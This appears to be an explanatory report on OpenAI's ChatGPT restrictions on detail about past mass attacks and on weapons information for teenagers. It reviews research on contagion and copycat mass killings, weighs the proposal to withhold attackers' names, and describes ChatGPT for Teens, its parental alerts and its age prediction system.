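The most serious difficulty is whether the limits cover wars and state massacres. Soldiers' massacres of civilians at My Lai in 1968 and Srebrenica in 1995 would fit a broad definition of a mass attack. But historians and war-crimes courts have to establish who died, how, and with what weapons, and vagueness about the death toll could help people who deny the killings. The limits probably do not extend to wars, because OpenAI's concern about notoriety makes much more sense for individuals who attack strangers to become famous than for armies. This is an inference from the rule's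 purpose, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

It is harder to tell whether the limits cover terrorism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were mass attacks by any ordinary definition, and how the hijackers got their weapons through security helps explain why airport security works as it does now. If ChatGPT applied the limits strictly, it would have to be vague about one of the most thoroughly documented events of the century.

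OpenAI may answer some open questions later. It said it would update the restrictions over time, according to Europa Press, and Rijo noted that the promised Community Safety Report will include policy changes.

### Do the limits reach products other than ChatGPT?

OpenAI's wording refers only to ChatGPT. Other companies build products that use OpenAI's models directly, through its developer interface (API), without going through ChatGPT. Whether the limits reach those products probably depends on how OpenAI applies them. If it trains a model to give less detail about past attacks, the change is likely to carry over to other products that use the same model. If it adds instructions or a filter to ChatGPT alone, those products would not be affected. OpenAI does not seem to have said which method it will use.

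The usage policies that took effect on 20 November are mainly rules about what people may do with OpenAI's tools, whereas the mass-attack limits govern what ChatGPT says in reply. The change that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) described requires services to get OpenAI's approval before giving other people direct access to its models, and does not concern past attacks.

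An app that only builds a model into its own features does not need that approval, but the other policies still apply. Its makers therefore can't use the model to help someone commit violence. Describing an attacker's weapons in a history app is different, and a ban on violent use would not obviously require the app to leave them out.

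## Does detailed information about past attacks lead to new ones?

Some attackers have studied earlier ones closely and wanted to become famous for killing. It is less clear that publicity about one attack makes others more likely, and even less clear that withholding details prevents attacks.

People often confuse these claims, which need different kinds of evidence. To find out whether attacks cluster because of publicity, researchers need the dates of many attacks and a measure of the coverage. To show that a particular attacker studied his predecessors, they need what he wrote, posted or searched for. Testing whether withholding details works is harder, because it requires comparing attacks with and without the restriction. A killer's diary can prove that he admired an earlier killer, but not that he would not have attacked if he had known less about that person.

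### Do attacks come in clusters?

The best-known evidence that past attacks lead to new ones comes from *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015). The United States had no comprehensive federal record, so the researchers used lists compiled by private organisations. They took 232 mass killings between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four victims, from USA Today. The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, was their source for 188 school shootings from the late 1990s to 2013, and for 373 other shootings in which at least three people were hit but no more than three died.

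These categories are broader than "mass attacks". A count of killings with four or more victims includes cases in which men murder their families at home, and the school shootings killed an average of one person each.

The researchers' model treats an attack like a case of an infectious disease. It assumes a background rate of attacks, which can change over the years. Each attack adds some risk of another, which is highest immediately afterwards and fades exponentially. The expected number of attacks on any day is the background rate plus the risk remaining from all earlier attacks. The researchers estimated how many further attacks each one led to and how long the effect lasted, then tested whether this model fitted the dates of the attacks better than a model with no contagion.

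| Type of attack | Number | Further attacks per attack (95% interval) | Average duration in days (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass killings | 232 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.56) | 13.3 (4.6 to 58.6) | 0.004 |
| Mass killings with guns | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13.2 (4.3 to 46.8) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without guns | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 11.9 (3.2 to 89.5) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 12.9 (5.4 to 53.3) | below 0.001 |
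| Shootings with three or fewer deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 (0 to 90) | 0.18 |

An estimate of 0.30 means ten mass killings with guns lead directly to about three more. A low p-value means the dates of the killings would be surprising if there were no contagion.

The 13 days are an average, although later writers often treat them as a two-week window. In the model, half of the added risk falls within about nine days, and more than a third comes after day 13. The true average could be anywhere from four days to nearly seven weeks. The daily effect is small in absolute terms. Mass killings with guns happened about once every 12.5 days, or 0.08 a day, and in the model one such killing adds about 0.02 to the number expected the next day.

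Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among the less deadly shootings, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. That may be right, but their estimate of contagion for these shootings, 0.28, is almost the same as their estimate for mass killings, and much less precise. The data therefore don't show that less deadly shootings are less contagious.

The larger problem is that the researchers had the dates of attacks but no measure of news coverage. They began with the idea that media attention gives vulnerable people the thought of an attack, but acknowledged that they had tested for contagion "by whatever means". Attacks that were close in time were not especially close in place. That pattern would be expected if national news spread the idea, but anything else that affected the whole country at once could also produce it.

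The researchers also warned that biases in the lists might have created the clustering. The Brady Campaign, for instance, built its list of school shootings from media reports. If newspapers are more likely to report minor school shootings in the weeks after a famous one, the list will contain a cluster even if the shootings were evenly spread.

### Could the clusters be chance?

Random dates also form clusters by chance. Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, therefore compared the real clusters with those in 500 simulations. Each simulation had 232 random dates, matching the number of killings on USA Today's list. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, though they thought longer-term copycat effects might exist.

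They also compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. This comparison is more relevant to reporting rules, because if publicity drives contagion, the most publicised killings should be followed by the most new ones. The result is more persuasive because Lankford is a leading advocate of changing how the media cover mass shooters, and evidence of short-term contagion would have helped his case.

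*Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez, 2018) uses two conflicting studies to argue that some common statistical methods are not sensitive enough to detect contagion. Many researchers count events by period. If the periods are two weeks long, two killings a day apart can look the same as two killings 13 days apart. A method that uses exact dates preserves these differences in timing and can detect subtler patterns.

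This is a good reason not to treat a failure to find contagion as proof that there is none. But a more sensitive method also detects clusters with other causes, so it doesn't help show that publicity was responsible.

In *Random Acts of Violence?*, Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson examined 323 mass killings between January 2006 and October 2016 and found them spread evenly over time. Within categories such as family killings and public killings, the pattern also appeared to be "memoryless", meaning the chance of another killing did not depend on how recently the last one had happened. King told the University of Illinois that people hear more about mass killings and wonder whether they are becoming more frequent, but that the overall rate had held steady. Killings can occur in short bursts even when the rate over ten years is even, so the memoryless pattern is stronger evidence against contagion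 than the steady rate. It does not rule out a killing in one category prompting a killing in another.

The most relevant summary of this research is in *When severe violence becomes a script*, an October 2026 paper about mothers with psychosis who kill their children. It cites Fox and colleagues, who examined publicity directly rather than only the dates of shootings. They found that shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. The paper also cites a review by Dubow and colleagues, who called the evidence on whole populations mixed but concluded that publicised shootings evidently serve as models for some individuals.

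Researchers are still studying the question, and Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025) returned to it last November in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion*. A short-term rise in attacks after publicised ones is plausible but unproven, and if there is one, the evidence that news coverage causes it is weak.

### Attackers who studied earlier attackers

The evidence about individuals is much stronger. Many attackers have said outright that they wanted to be famous, and some contacted news organisations to make sure of it. Lankford and Madfis, in *Don’t Name Them, Don’t Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, a proposal first published online in 2017, brought together several counts:

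- Lankford documented 24 offenders who clearly wanted fame, and cited many others for whom the evidence was circumstantial.
- Follman and Andrews found that the 1999 attack at Columbine High School in Colorado had inspired at least 21 copycat shootings and 53 thwarted plots in the United States over 15 years.
- Langman found at least 32 attackers who regarded the Columbine killers as role models, and at least eight who regarded the 2007 Virginia Tech killer as one.

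An attacker who cites an earlier one may later be cited himself. In 2015, a man who shot two journalists in Roanoke, Virginia, cited the man who had killed people at a Charleston church two months earlier. The attacker at an Oregon college then cited the Roanoke gunman. The attacker at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had written about his "catalog of mass murderers" and joined online debates over which school shooting was the most famous.

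These counts show that some attackers imitate others, but not how common this is. Researchers can count only the attackers who left some trace of a role model. The counts also omit everyone who read the same material and never hurt anybody, probably a far larger group. *When severe violence becomes a script* also reviews work by Helfgott, who found that research on copycat crime in general consisted mostly of anecdotes.

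It is also hard to tell whether the attacker's fascination with earlier killers gave him the idea of an attack, or whether he had already decided to kill and went looking for examples. His writings could look much the same in either case.

Lankford and Madfis report that fame-seeking attackers kill and wound more than twice as many people as other active shooters, on average. They think this is because killing more people brings more coverage, and there is good evidence that some attackers reasoned this way. The Oregon attacker wrote that killing more people seemed to bring more of the limelight. Duwe found that The New York Times was in fact more likely to feature mass murderers who had killed and wounded more people.

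But the difference in casualties may be partly because police and reporters investigate the deadliest attackers most thoroughly, and so are more likely to discover that those attackers wanted fame. Attackers who hurt fewer people may have wanted fame just as much without anyone finding out.

### Do attackers copy methods?

An attack can inspire someone to commit another without copying its methods. Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, distinguish a contagion effect, in which coverage incites people to attack, from an imitation effect, in which it lets them learn from earlier attackers. Much of the case for withholding information about weapons depends on the imitation effect, while the research on fame is mostly about contagion.

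Research on ordinary crime gives some support to the idea that people copy techniques. Surette found that a minority of imprisoned offenders said they had attempted a crime they had seen depicted, and they had usually copied the technique. However, he concluded that copycat crime is more common when the crime is a means to an end, such as theft, because the media can supply usable instructions. It is rarer in violence that expresses anger or hatred, where people mostly lack a motive rather than instructions, as *When severe violence becomes a script* explains.

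Mass attacks have features of both groups. Many express a grievance, but they also take planning, and an attacker may want to know what worked before. Surette's findings suggest that technical details matter less for mass attacks than for burglary, but not that such details are harmless in the hands of someone who already has a motive.

### The proposal to withhold names and faces

Lankford and Madfis want news organisations to stop publishing the names and pictures of mass shooters, including past ones, and to "report everything else about these crimes in as much detail as desired". They would make an exception while police are searching for an escaped suspect. They would also let news organisations publish important footage of an attacker with his face blurred.

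The pair reason that an attacker who expects to remain anonymous has less to gain. The public also learns very little from a name and a face, so newspapers would lose almost nothing by omitting them. But the pair think two existing campaigns, Don't Name Them and No Notoriety, went too far by trying to move attention away from attackers altogether. Researchers depend on published reports to study attackers, and relatives and friends need to know what warning signs look like. Lankford also told The Journalist's Resource that details of an attacker's behaviour can be important for understanding those signs.

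Lankford and Madfis cite several precedents for withholding names or images. American sports broadcasters don't show fans who run onto the field, and most news organisations don't name victims of sexual assault. Many Finnish outlets refused to name the attacker after a school massacre in Kauhajoki. In Canada, where the law protects the identity of young suspects, newspapers covered a 2016 shooting in La Loche closely without naming the 17-year-old. These examples show that the media can follow such a rule, but not that it reduces attacks, which Lankford and Madfis don't claim to have measured. They write that it may be impossible to predict how many people the change would deter, but that even a small reduction would matter a great deal to those it saved.

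A small reduction in mass killings would be hard to detect. The United States has one mass killing with guns every 12.5 days, or about 29 a year. A policy that prevented a tenth of them would save many lives but lower the annual count by only three, and chance alone can easily move the count up or down by five. Researchers would need many years of data, and gun laws, policing and the internet would also change in that time.

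The pair also recognise that names and pictures would leak onto blogs and social media. They reply that fame-seekers usually want recognition from major news organisations and wouldn't be satisfied with a few posts on a message board. This is plausible for the attackers they quote, but less convincing for someone whose social life is mostly online and who mainly wants to impress an internet forum.

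### How does this compare with OpenAI's rule?

OpenAI's mass-attack limits restrict almost exactly the details that Lankford and Madfis would let newspapers publish.

| Detail | Lankford and Madfis's proposal for the media | OpenAI's limits for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name and picture | Withhold | Not mentioned |
| Weapons, and how the attacker got them | Publish | Restrict |
| Reconstruction of the attack | Publish | Restrict |
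| Detailed comparisons of how much harm attacks caused | Publish | Restrict |
| Warning signs before the attack | Publish | Allow |

One of the reports that Lankford and Madfis cite as a good example is a Canadian newspaper's moment-by-moment reconstruction of the La Loche shooting. But under its new limits, ChatGPT is not supposed to write that kind of reconstruction.

Both rules could be sensible, because they apply to different things. A newspaper shows an attacker's face to millions of people who didn't ask to see it, and the hope of that exposure may motivate the next attacker. ChatGPT answers one person in private, so naming a killer adds nothing noticeable to his fame, and withholding the name would do little to discourage anyone who wanted to be famous. But ChatGPT can hold the attention of someone already fascinated by killers, or help him learn from them.

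That makes the research on fame an awkward basis for OpenAI's rule as a whole. It best supports the limit on comparing how much harm attacks caused. Some attackers thought of killing as a competition, which fits OpenAI's concern about notoriety, as quoted by Europa Press. A chatbot that ranked killers by death toll would give someone who thought this way a number to try to exceed.

The research gives much less support to the limits on weapons and reconstructions. Knowing which rifle a killer used doesn't make him more famous. A better argument for these limits is that they might keep people from learning practical methods from past attacks, but Surette's findings give it only modest support. OpenAI could still reasonably restrict such details as a precaution, since an attack can do enormous harm and most users lose little without them. But it can't cite Lankford and Madfis in support, because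 they think the media should publish these details.

### Does research on suicide help?

Advocates of restraint often point to suicide, because the evidence there is better. Lankford and Madfis note that publicity about suicides can temporarily raise the suicide rate, and that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, among others, have warned the media about this.

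The effect can be large. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* fitted a model of contagion to American data from around the death of the actor Robin Williams in 2014. It estimated that the memory of people who had died by suicide came to affect those already considering it three times as strongly. The corresponding rate for people who weren't considering suicide rose more than a thousandfold, though presumably from a very low level. The model reproduced the rise in deaths and in calls to a crisis line. These figures come from a model of one exceptionally famous death, so they are weak evidence of the effect of an ordinary news report.

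Some of this probably carries over to mass attacks, because many attackers are suicidal too. In the data that Towers and colleagues used in 2015, 46% of those who committed mass killings with guns died by suicide, counting those who provoked the police into shooting them. Someone who wants to die and feels wronged may be receptive to the story of someone else who died taking revenge.

But mass killings differ from suicide in important ways. Suicide is common enough for researchers to detect a change in the rate within weeks, while mass killings are so rare that researchers still disagree about whether there is any change. Many people think about suicide at some time, but very few seriously consider massacring strangers, so publicity about a massacre reaches far fewer people it might influence. Mass attacks also usually take more preparation, which gives the person time to reconsider and others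 time to notice.

The comparison also supports different parts of the two rules. Guidelines for reporting on suicide usually advise against describing the method in detail, which is closer to OpenAI's limit on weapons than to anything in Lankford and Madfis's proposal. The advice makes sense for suicide because a person in a crisis may act quickly on a method they have just read about. A would-be mass attacker already knows that guns kill and would rarely need the name of a particular model. Learning how an earlier attacker got a gun might be more useful to him.

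### Has anyone isolated the effect of a chatbot?

None of the studies whose results are described here isolates the effect of a chatbot. The mass killings that Towers, Lankford and King analysed and the attacks that Lankford and Madfis discuss all happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At most, this research can show the effects of news and online communities.

Even those two are hard to separate. The Sandy Hook attacker took part in online debates about mass killers, but he could also have learnt about them from films and news reports. An attacker today might read a news story, discuss it on a forum and then ask ChatGPT about it. His chat logs would show what he asked and what answers he got, but not whether he would have attacked without those answers. The same is true of the logs in the Florida State University case.

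A chatbot could have a stronger effect than a newspaper on a person already fixated on a killer, especially if it agrees with the person's view of the killer. It could also have a weaker effect, or even a helpful one, if it challenges that view or persuades the person to talk to someone. Research on news coverage can't show which is more common, because reading a newspaper doesn't involve a conversation.

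## What further limits apply only to teenagers?

Under the teen weapons limits, ChatGPT is to withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if they have shown no sign of violent intent. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's earlier rules prohibited help with planning or carrying out violence, and limited help that could lead a teenager to find or obtain a weapon. The October change extends the limits to details of how a weapon operates. The earlier rules would probably have limited ChatGPT's answer to a 16-year-old who asked where to buy a crossbow, and the new ones could also limit its answer about how to restring it. Chen's headline mentions only firearms, but OpenAI's wording is "weapons", which could also cover knives, bows and pepper spray.

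Teenagers can still use ChatGPT to prevent or de-escalate violence, find support and contact an adult they trust, according to Bot Mutiny. So a boy who learns that a friend has brought a knife to school can ask how to calm the friend down and whom to tell. It is less clear whether ChatGPT would explain how to take the knife away, because advice on disarming someone is also advice on fighting.

### Caution by default

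ChatGPT adjusts how cautious it is with an adult based on what that person has written recently. Suppose a man asks how the motion sensor in a burglar alarm works. ChatGPT answers normally if his recent chats are unremarkable. But if he wrote last week about getting even with a neighbour, it may treat that as a warning sign and leave out anything that would help him get past the sensor.

A teenager is to get the guarded answer from the start, whatever their recent chats contain.

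This rule has the advantage of not requiring ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, which OpenAI is still learning to do. A teenager who is planning an attack but never mentions it gets no more practical help than any other teenager.

The great majority of teenagers the rule restricts mean no harm, because serious violence by teenagers is rare. To use an invented figure, if one in every 100,000 teenagers who asked about weapons were dangerous, the rule would restrict 99,999 others for each dangerous one.

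### The rest of ChatGPT for Teens

The weapons limits were added to ChatGPT for Teens, which already differed from the adult version in many ways, most of which have little to do with violence. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a sheet comparing the two versions, describes the adult one as balancing safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy. The teenage version adds protection against harmful topics and encourages users to seek real-world support.

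Some of the strictest rules cover roleplay, in which ChatGPT plays a character. Fox News reported that, with teenagers, OpenAI's models must avoid immersive romantic roleplay, and sexual or violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. The ban on violent roleplay could affect a teenager who wants to act out a battle from a fantasy game.

ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language outside roleplay. When OpenAI launched the teenage version in August, it added that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or is conscious. These rules are meant to stop a teenager from treating the program as a partner or a replacement for friends.

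OpenAI's launch post lists self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities among the areas where teenagers get extra protection, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT's answers to teenagers on these topics differ from its answers to adults. The most concrete measure on self-harm is an alert to parents.

Other features affect how teenagers study and how long they spend on ChatGPT:

- Study Mode takes a pupil through a problem with guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer. If a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment, a reminder can direct them to this mode.
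- Study hours turn Study Mode on automatically for new chats at set times.
- Break reminders appear after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).
- Quiet hours block ChatGPT entirely at set times.

OpenAI also does not currently show advertisements to teenagers, whether or not they pay for ChatGPT.

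### From parental controls to a teenage version

OpenAI's first major step, the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, relied heavily on parents. Teenagers whose accounts were linked to a parent's automatically got extra protection from graphic content and some kinds of roleplay. Age prediction was still in development, and OpenAI called the controls the most effective way for parents to make sure their children got the teenage settings until it was ready, in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch post.

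The company then set out its approach in a policy document, the Teen Safety Blueprint, and added the under-18 principles to its Model Spec in December 2025. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put protection before a teenager's autonomy when there is a risk to safety. OpenAI's *Updating model spec with teen protections* also announced a guide for families, reviewed by ConnectSafely and members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being.

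By June 2026 OpenAI was giving parents a smaller role. It wrote in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that companies should build in safeguards by default, and that responsibility for young people's safety should not fall mainly on young people or their parents. ChatGPT for Teens, which followed in August, combined several tools from the previous year and applied its protections even to teenagers whose parents had never opened the settings.

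OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while facing a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes the allegations that ChatGPT contributed to such harm.

### How a parent links an account

Default protections don't give parents any control over ChatGPT or tell them when something has gone wrong. For that, parent and teenager have to link their accounts, as OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains:

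1. The parent opens the parental controls in ChatGPT's settings and sends an invitation to the teenager's phone number or email address. A teenager can also invite a parent.
2. The other person accepts.
3. The parent selects the teenager's name and changes the settings.

A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If parents live apart, only one can receive the alerts.

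Most features are on by default, and the parent decides which to turn off. These include voice conversations, image generation, saved memories and a health feature that can connect to medical data. A setting that lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models is also on by default. Study Mode, study hours and quiet hours are off by default. The teenager can't change any setting that the parent manages.

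None of these settings removes the limits on weapons information for teenagers. "Reduce sensitive content" covers graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. A parent may be able to turn it off, but OpenAI's other protections for teenagers remain. So a mother who takes her son hunting has no obvious way to let ChatGPT answer his questions about a rifle.

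Linking accounts does not let parents read their child's conversations, see the chat history or monitor activity in real time. OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript either, even after an alert.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent gets a notice, which gives them a reason to ask why, but the alerts stop and the parent loses control of the settings. This is a serious gap in cases of possible violence, because a teenager who wants to hide something can unlink the accounts before writing anything that would trigger an alert.

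The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says that users can then reinstate some protections, including parental controls, but the parental controls page says that the user would have to agree to link the accounts again.

### When does a parent get an alert?

OpenAI started with alerts about self-harm in 2025 and has since added alerts about eating disorders and violence.

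| What happens | Review before the alert | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a serious risk of self-harm | Specially trained reviewers | In force |
| Signs of disordered eating that could affect health | Specially trained reviewers | In force |
| Account ban over violence | May differ from the review for self-harm | In force since July 2026 |
| ChatGPT ends a chat over violence | May differ from the review for self-harm | Gradually rolling out |
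| Account pause over violence | May differ from the review for self-harm | Gradually rolling out |

In an update to its 2025 launch post, OpenAI wrote that it does not intend the July alert to notify parents about fiction, gaming, news, politics, general anger or abstract questions. The company consulted Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, called notifying parents "a critical first step" but said keeping young people safe would take many other measures.

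The July alert reaches parents late, because OpenAI sends it only after finding a serious breach and banning the account. An alert about an ended chat or a paused account could reach them much earlier.

At the end of October, OpenAI was only "working to introduce" the alert for paused accounts. Its parental controls page from around then mentioned neither that alert nor one for ended chats. By early December the page described both as "gradually rolling out", so at least part of the October programme seems to have started reaching users. OpenAI now calls the account pause a "temporary suspension".

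The two new alerts cover only typed chats in ChatGPT's ordinary mode, because only those chats can lead to an ended conversation or an account pause. A teenager who talks about hurting a classmate in voice mode, in Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) or in ChatGPT Work (a separate mode that can run code and browse the web) would not trigger either alert.

Parents who do get an alert may see a brief description of the concern, any action taken on the account, and places to find help, but the alert doesn't include the conversation. A father might learn that ChatGPT had ended a chat over violence without learning whether his daughter had threatened someone or written an unusually bloody story. He would have to ask her, as OpenAI recommends.

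This compromise has some merit, because teenagers who expect their parents to read everything may stop asking for help, especially about problems at home. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions OpenAI's premise that safety and privacy must conflict, and notes that people have used child safety as a "cudgel" against privacy before. Reporting serious concerns while keeping transcripts private shows that safety and privacy can be partly compatible. But the arrangement only works if the alerts arrive, and testers who discussed self-harm on newly linked accounts received none. OpenAI disputes this finding.

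### The case for a separate rule on weapons

The best argument for the teen weapons limits is that OpenAI can't reliably identify the few dangerous teenagers from what they type. So withholding the riskiest details from all teenagers may be safer than waiting for one to reveal a plan.

Most teenagers also have better sources of practical instruction. A shooting coach can watch how a pupil handles a rifle and notice if something seems wrong. ChatGPT usually has only the question to go on, and its user may be alone and upset. Even when a teenager's question is innocent, the limits may do some good if they lead the teenager to ask a coach instead.

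Age limits already apply to weapons themselves. In the United States, for example, licensed dealers can't sell a rifle to anyone under 18. That law is only partly comparable to ChatGPT's limits, though, because it restricts buying guns and still lets a library lend a teenager a book about them.

The Tumbler Ridge and Florida shootings are weak evidence for limits that apply only to teenagers, since neither involved a suspect under 18. Such limits might matter earlier, while someone is still becoming interested in violence, but OpenAI has published no evidence that they do.

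### Teenagers with good reasons to ask

The main objection is that many teenagers have lawful and sensible reasons to ask about weapons and security systems. How much the limits affect them depends on how strictly ChatGPT interprets "practical information" that someone could misuse.

A 14-year-old preparing for a hunting safety course might ask how to unload a shotgun before climbing a fence. The answer is practical information about a weapon, but its purpose is to prevent an accident. Refusing to give it would make little sense, particularly if he is already out with the gun. ChatGPT could at least direct him to an official handbook that covers the subject.

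The limits are harder to apply to shooting sports. A young biathlete, who has to ski and shoot, might ask why her shots drift to one side in a crosswind and how to adjust her sights. The question is normal for her sport, but the answer would help anyone shoot more accurately. If OpenAI means the limits to be strict, they probably cover this kind of detail, and she would have to ask her coach.

School work should usually cause less trouble. An essay on how the machine gun changed the First World War needs history and general principles, and very little about operating the gun. Engineering projects are more likely to run into the limits. In its launch post, OpenAI praises three teenagers in Virginia who used AI while developing a system that finds disaster survivors through Wi-Fi signals. A pupil building a burglar alarm with similar technology would need to know what sets it off and what it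 might miss, and the same information could help a burglar.

The most troubling case is a frightened teenager, such as a girl whose former boyfriend keeps coming to her house. She might ask which door locks are easy to force so that her family can replace theirs. ChatGPT can still offer her support and suggest that she talk to a trusted adult, but that won't tell her whether the lock is secure. For a teenager who fears a parent, that adult will have to be someone outside the home.

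OpenAI could reduce these drawbacks without abandoning the default. It could exempt safe handling, secure storage and protection against break-ins, while withholding details on modifying weapons or defeating alarms. It could also let a parent with a linked account permit questions about a particular sport. Parental permission would be riskier, because parents may not know that their child is thinking about violence, and it wouldn't help teenagers without a linked account.

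As with the mass-attack limits, teenagers can look elsewhere for what ChatGPT withholds. The other source may not suggest help or alert a parent, and OpenAI would lose a chance to notice a dangerous teenager.

### Should teenagers use ChatGPT at all?

In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI argues against excluding teenagers altogether, although doing so could avoid many of these problems. It compares the idea to asking an earlier generation to stay off the internet until they turned 18, and says teenagers who had to wait would be less prepared to use one of the defining technologies of their time. In June, OpenAI had also compared access to safe AI with the spread of printed books and teachers that made mass literacy possible, and said such AI could bring personalised learning to people who have few other sources of help.

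Nearly one in three teenagers in the United States talk to a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center findings cited by NBC Palm Springs. If ChatGPT excluded teenagers, many would probably move to another product. A pupil with nobody at home who can explain algebra could also lose a useful tutor.

The comparison with the internet is less reassuring than OpenAI suggests, because parents and schools have spent decades trying to protect children from parts of the internet. Even without showing teenagers advertisements, OpenAI has a commercial reason to want them as users, since people who grow up with ChatGPT may keep paying for it as adults.

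Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, has become much more critical. In 2025 one of its directors called the parental controls "a good starting point". In October 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product for now and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version suited to their age.

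The two sides are closer in principle than that rating suggests. OpenAI says access must come with protections designed for teenagers, and the institute would apparently accept access once such protections work. They disagree about whether teenagers should use ChatGPT while OpenAI is still fixing it. Keeping teenagers off would protect them from its failures, but they would also lose homework help and the chance to ask about a friend who has a knife, which the weapons limits still allow.

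## How does ChatGPT decide who is a teenager?

ChatGPT uses the age a person states and age prediction, which can overrule an adult's stated age. OpenAI has not published how often the prediction is wrong, but a leaked figure from early 2026 suggested that it mistook about one in eight minors for adults.

The trade publication Biometric Update prefers the term "age inference" to "age prediction" in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. "Age inference" is arguably more accurate, since the system estimates someone's current age.

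### From a stated age to an estimate

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that teenagers who state their real age don't need to open a new account or change any setting to get the teen version. A 15-year-old can easily type an adult's date of birth, but age prediction can still place that account in the teen version.

The signals for predicting age listed in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) include the age of the account, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page adds the general topics a person talks about. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), notes from OpenAI's April meeting with European online safety centres, also lists language and device settings. All three lists give examples, so the full set may be longer.

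None of these signals proves much by itself. An account that asks about quadratic equations at half past four on most weekdays could belong to a pupil, but also to a maths teacher or a father helping with homework. The system has to combine many such signals, and OpenAI has not revealed how much weight each one carries. OpenAI did say that using the system on real accounts helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, so the weights have probably changed since January.

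Users close to the age limit are likely to be the hardest to classify. A 17-year-old and a classmate who turned 18 last week may have the same homework and keep the same hours. The system's errors are less worrying if most of the teenagers it misses are 17 than if many are 13, but a single error rate doesn't show their ages.

When OpenAI first described the plan, it promised to use the under-18 version if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. It repeated the promise in January. The rule in the April notes is stricter: accounts default to the under-18 version if there is "any uncertainty". Taken literally, that would put almost every unverified adult in the under-18 version, because an estimate based on behaviour is never certain. OpenAI must therefore allow some doubt when it treats an account as an adult's, but it has not said how much.

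### An estimate that can change

OpenAI can revise its estimate of a user's age at any time, so it may move someone who has used the adult version for years into ChatGPT for Teens. That person then gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age.

Reassessment makes the system more likely to catch a teenager who lied about their age, since a year of chats contains more clues than a week, but it also adds chances to misjudge an adult. If each monthly check wrongly flagged 1% of adults at random (an invented figure), about 11% would be flagged at least once in a year. The real increase would probably be smaller, because each check uses much of the same history and would tend to misjudge the same people.

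OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic switch from the teen version to the adult version, which the company is still introducing. The user and any parent with a linked account get about a week's notice. A user who is still under 18 can verify their age to keep the teen protections, but a parent can't do this for them.

This is the only formal remedy OpenAI describes when ChatGPT wrongly treats a teenager as an adult, and it depends on the teenager wanting to stay under the stricter rules. The notice to parents makes it somewhat more useful, but it doesn't help when a teenager claimed to be an adult from the start and never linked an account.

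### The way out through Persona

An adult who wants to leave the teen version opens the age verification page, which leads to Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If the user uploads an ID, Persona checks the date of birth on it and compares the photograph with the selfie. If the user submits only a selfie, Persona presumably estimates their age from their face, since OpenAI says it receives either a date of birth or "an age prediction" from Persona.

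ChatGPT may take a short time to remove the teen protections after Persona confirms that someone is an adult. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on the account, so a later change in the person's habits can't restore the protections.

In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But according to its current help page, only adults whom an updated estimate has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time. Others have to check whether the option is available to them, and OpenAI warns that its mobile apps show the "Verify age" button to some people who can't use it. An adult who has been in the teen version since opening an account could therefore have no immediate way to leave it. The page gives no reason why some accounts are ineligible.

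Most people can ignore the invitation to verify and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. But OpenAI requires some accounts to verify and sends them a separate notice, sometimes with a deadline.

### When did age prediction begin?

OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September 2025 and began rolling it out on 20 January 2026. The company's posts confirm both dates, and Panzer (2026) reported the rollout for Bloomberg the day it began, in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*.

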